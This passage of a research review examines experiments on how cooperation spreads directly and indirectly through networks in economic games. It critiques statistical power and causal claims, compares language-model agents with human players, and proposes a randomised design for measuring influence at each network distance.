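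Suri and Watts argue that Fowler and Christakis did not measure spread through a network in the usual sense. In the regrouped games, each person joins a new group every round, so the measured distance partly reflects how long people carry their own past behaviour forward. In a fixed network, a player can also keep responding to the same neighbours. The regrouped games are therefore better for studying what people carry from one set of strangers to the next, and fixed networks are better for studying whether a persistent source affects people beyond its neighbours.

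Programs provide stronger evidence about cause because the researchers choose what the programs contribute. But Suri and Watts ran the networks with and without programs in different weeks and did not randomize the order. To check whether contributions were falling over time, they ran more networks without programs at the end and found that contributions had, if anything, risen slightly. The test may also have been too small to detect weak indirect influence. If a program gives 6 points more than the person it replaces, an effect of 0.07 points per point would raise a contribution two steps away by only about 0.4 points.

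### A chain with one path

Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, point out that a fixed network contains many paths, so the influence of other players could hide an indirect effect. They therefore used a chain. Each chain started with a randomly assigned program that contributed either 9 or 1 of its 10 tokens in a one-round game with one person. That person then played a round with a second person, who then played with another partner.

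After meeting the generous program, the first person gave an average of 4.84 tokens in the next game, compared with 2.90 after meeting the selfish one. That is an increase of about 0.24 tokens for each extra token the program gave. The second person gave 3.81 tokens in the generous chains and 3.52 in the selfish chains. This difference, 0.04 tokens for each extra token from the program, was not significant.

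Liu and colleagues report direct but no indirect influence, but their data are consistent with both no indirect influence and the small amount that the direct effect predicts. If each person passes on 0.24 of a change, the expected effect after two steps is 0.06 per token, which predicts a difference of about 0.46 tokens between the two kinds of chain. The observed difference was 0.29, with a 95% interval from roughly −1.2 to +1.8. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.46 would take about 640 chains of each kind, and they had 31.

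They also conclude that selfishness has more influence than generosity, because contributions fell by 1.58 tokens after the selfish program and rose by only 0.56 after the generous one. There was no neutral program for comparison, so the difference could partly be drift. If people would have given about 0.5 tokens less in the second game anyway, the two programs had equally large effects. The second people in the chains showed no significant fall, which is some evidence against this explanation.

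Other evidence on this asymmetry is mixed. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013), Jordan, Rand and colleagues found that both cooperation and defection spread between neighbours in fixed networks, whereas three earlier experiments had found that only defection did. They suggest that showing players their neighbours' payoffs in the earlier experiments discouraged cooperation, since defectors usually earned more. But the neighbours in their own networks were all people rather than programs, so a neighbour's behaviour could have been a response to the player's earlier moves.

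### Persistent cooperators over 20 days

Indirect influence could matter more if some people keep cooperating for weeks. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues looked for such people in the 20-day experiment mentioned earlier. Players had a new random partner for each ten-round match, and the payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

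In at least 80% of their matches from day 7 onwards, 36 of the 94 people cooperated until their partner defected, although they earned less than the others. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. It was the other 58 who began defecting earlier in the match during the first week. After day 7, day-to-day changes were no longer statistically significant.

A calculation with these payoffs shows how the 36 could have kept the others from defecting earlier. Suppose 40% of players are resilient cooperators, and everyone else cooperates until a chosen round unless their partner defects first.

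| When the other 60% start defecting | A player's choices | Average points per match |
|---|---|---|
| Round 9 | Start in round 8 / round 9 | 48.0 / 47.6 |
| Round 5 | Start in round 4 / round 10 | 40.0 / 42.4 |

At first, a player earns more by defecting slightly earlier than the others. Once the others defect very early, the player earns more by waiting, because they can cooperate with a resilient cooperator for nine rounds and defect in the last. If there were no resilient cooperators and everyone else started defecting in round 5, a player would earn 40 points by starting in round 4 and only 36 by waiting until round 10.

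Mao and colleagues observed that a large minority kept cooperating and that the decline in cooperation levelled off. They didn't vary the number of resilient cooperators, so they couldn't establish that the minority caused the levelling off. Their claim that a large enough minority can permanently stop the decline comes from simulations with a learning model. The simulations show that this explanation is possible, but the 20 days of play can't show what would have happened in a population without such a minority.

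Jung and colleagues varied the number of persistent cooperators in their language-model groups. The uninstructed copies sometimes played the persistent cooperators, so a higher cooperation rate could come from direct influence alone. Measuring cooperation only in matches between two uninstructed copies would show whether the influence extended beyond matches with the persistent cooperators.

### Similar groups made of different individuals

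Researchers sometimes compare simulated groups with human ones to judge whether language models can stand in for people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models in a prisoner's dilemma that people had already played on large networks. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each on average, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In each round, every player made one choice that applied to all their neighbours.

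Llama 4 came closest to the human cooperation curve on the grid, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had, and was similar on both networks. Because the researchers picked the best match out of nine, some of the agreement on the grid could be luck.

The individual players were less alike. The table shows the average cooperation rate, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

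| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Varying numbers of neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |

On the grid, people differed from one another much more than the copies of Llama 4 did. On the other network, the spread was similar, but the copies' distribution of individual rates was further from the human distribution than that of a baseline in which every player tosses the same biased coin. The baseline had an advantage because the researchers set the coin's bias to the average human rate.

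The models also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People became more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. On the grid, copies of Llama 4 that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did. If the neighbours' cooperation caused this change, adding cooperative neighbours would make these copies defect more, even though the group's cooperation curve looks roughly like that of human groups.

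Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce a group's overall behaviour without reproducing individual decisions. The difference between people and models is less certain for responses than for cooperation rates, because the analysis pools players with different general levels of cooperation, which can distort a response gap. People varied more than the models did, so pooling could account for part of the difference in responses.

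### Measuring influence at each distance

A researcher can measure direct and indirect influence by randomising both what some players do and where they are in the network:

1. Set up many separate networks of the same shape, and choose one or more positions at random in each.
2. Put programs that always cooperate in the chosen positions in a random half of the networks, and programs that always defect in the other half.
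3. Before play begins, record how many steps each remaining player is from the nearest program.
4. For each distance, calculate the average cooperation rate in each network, and compare the two groups of networks.

A third group of networks, with ordinary players in the chosen positions, would show whether the cooperative programs raised cooperation or the defecting ones lowered it. If some positions have more neighbours than others, the researcher should compare players who hold the same position in different networks, with the programs in the same places. Otherwise, well-connected players will be overrepresented near the programs.

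Players in the same network are not independent, just as rounds in the same match are not, so twenty networks of 24 players provide 20 independent observations, not 480. Effects shrink as they spread, so detecting distant effects takes many more networks than detecting direct ones. If each player passes on 30% of a change, detecting the effect one step further away takes about 11 times as many networks.

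The timing of effects provides a check on the experiment. If all players move at once and see only their neighbours' moves, a program can't affect its neighbours before round 2 or players two steps away before round 3. If players two steps away behave differently in round 2, the difference must therefore come from chance or a flaw in the experiment.

To test whether an effect passes through a particular player, the researcher can replace that player with a program that ignores its neighbours. If the effect on more distant players disappears, it depended on that player's response. With software agents, the researcher can instead hold that player's moves fixed, much as when calculating agent-specific effects. Varying the number of programs next to each player would also show whether two programs influence a player more than one does, or less, as Suri and Watts found.
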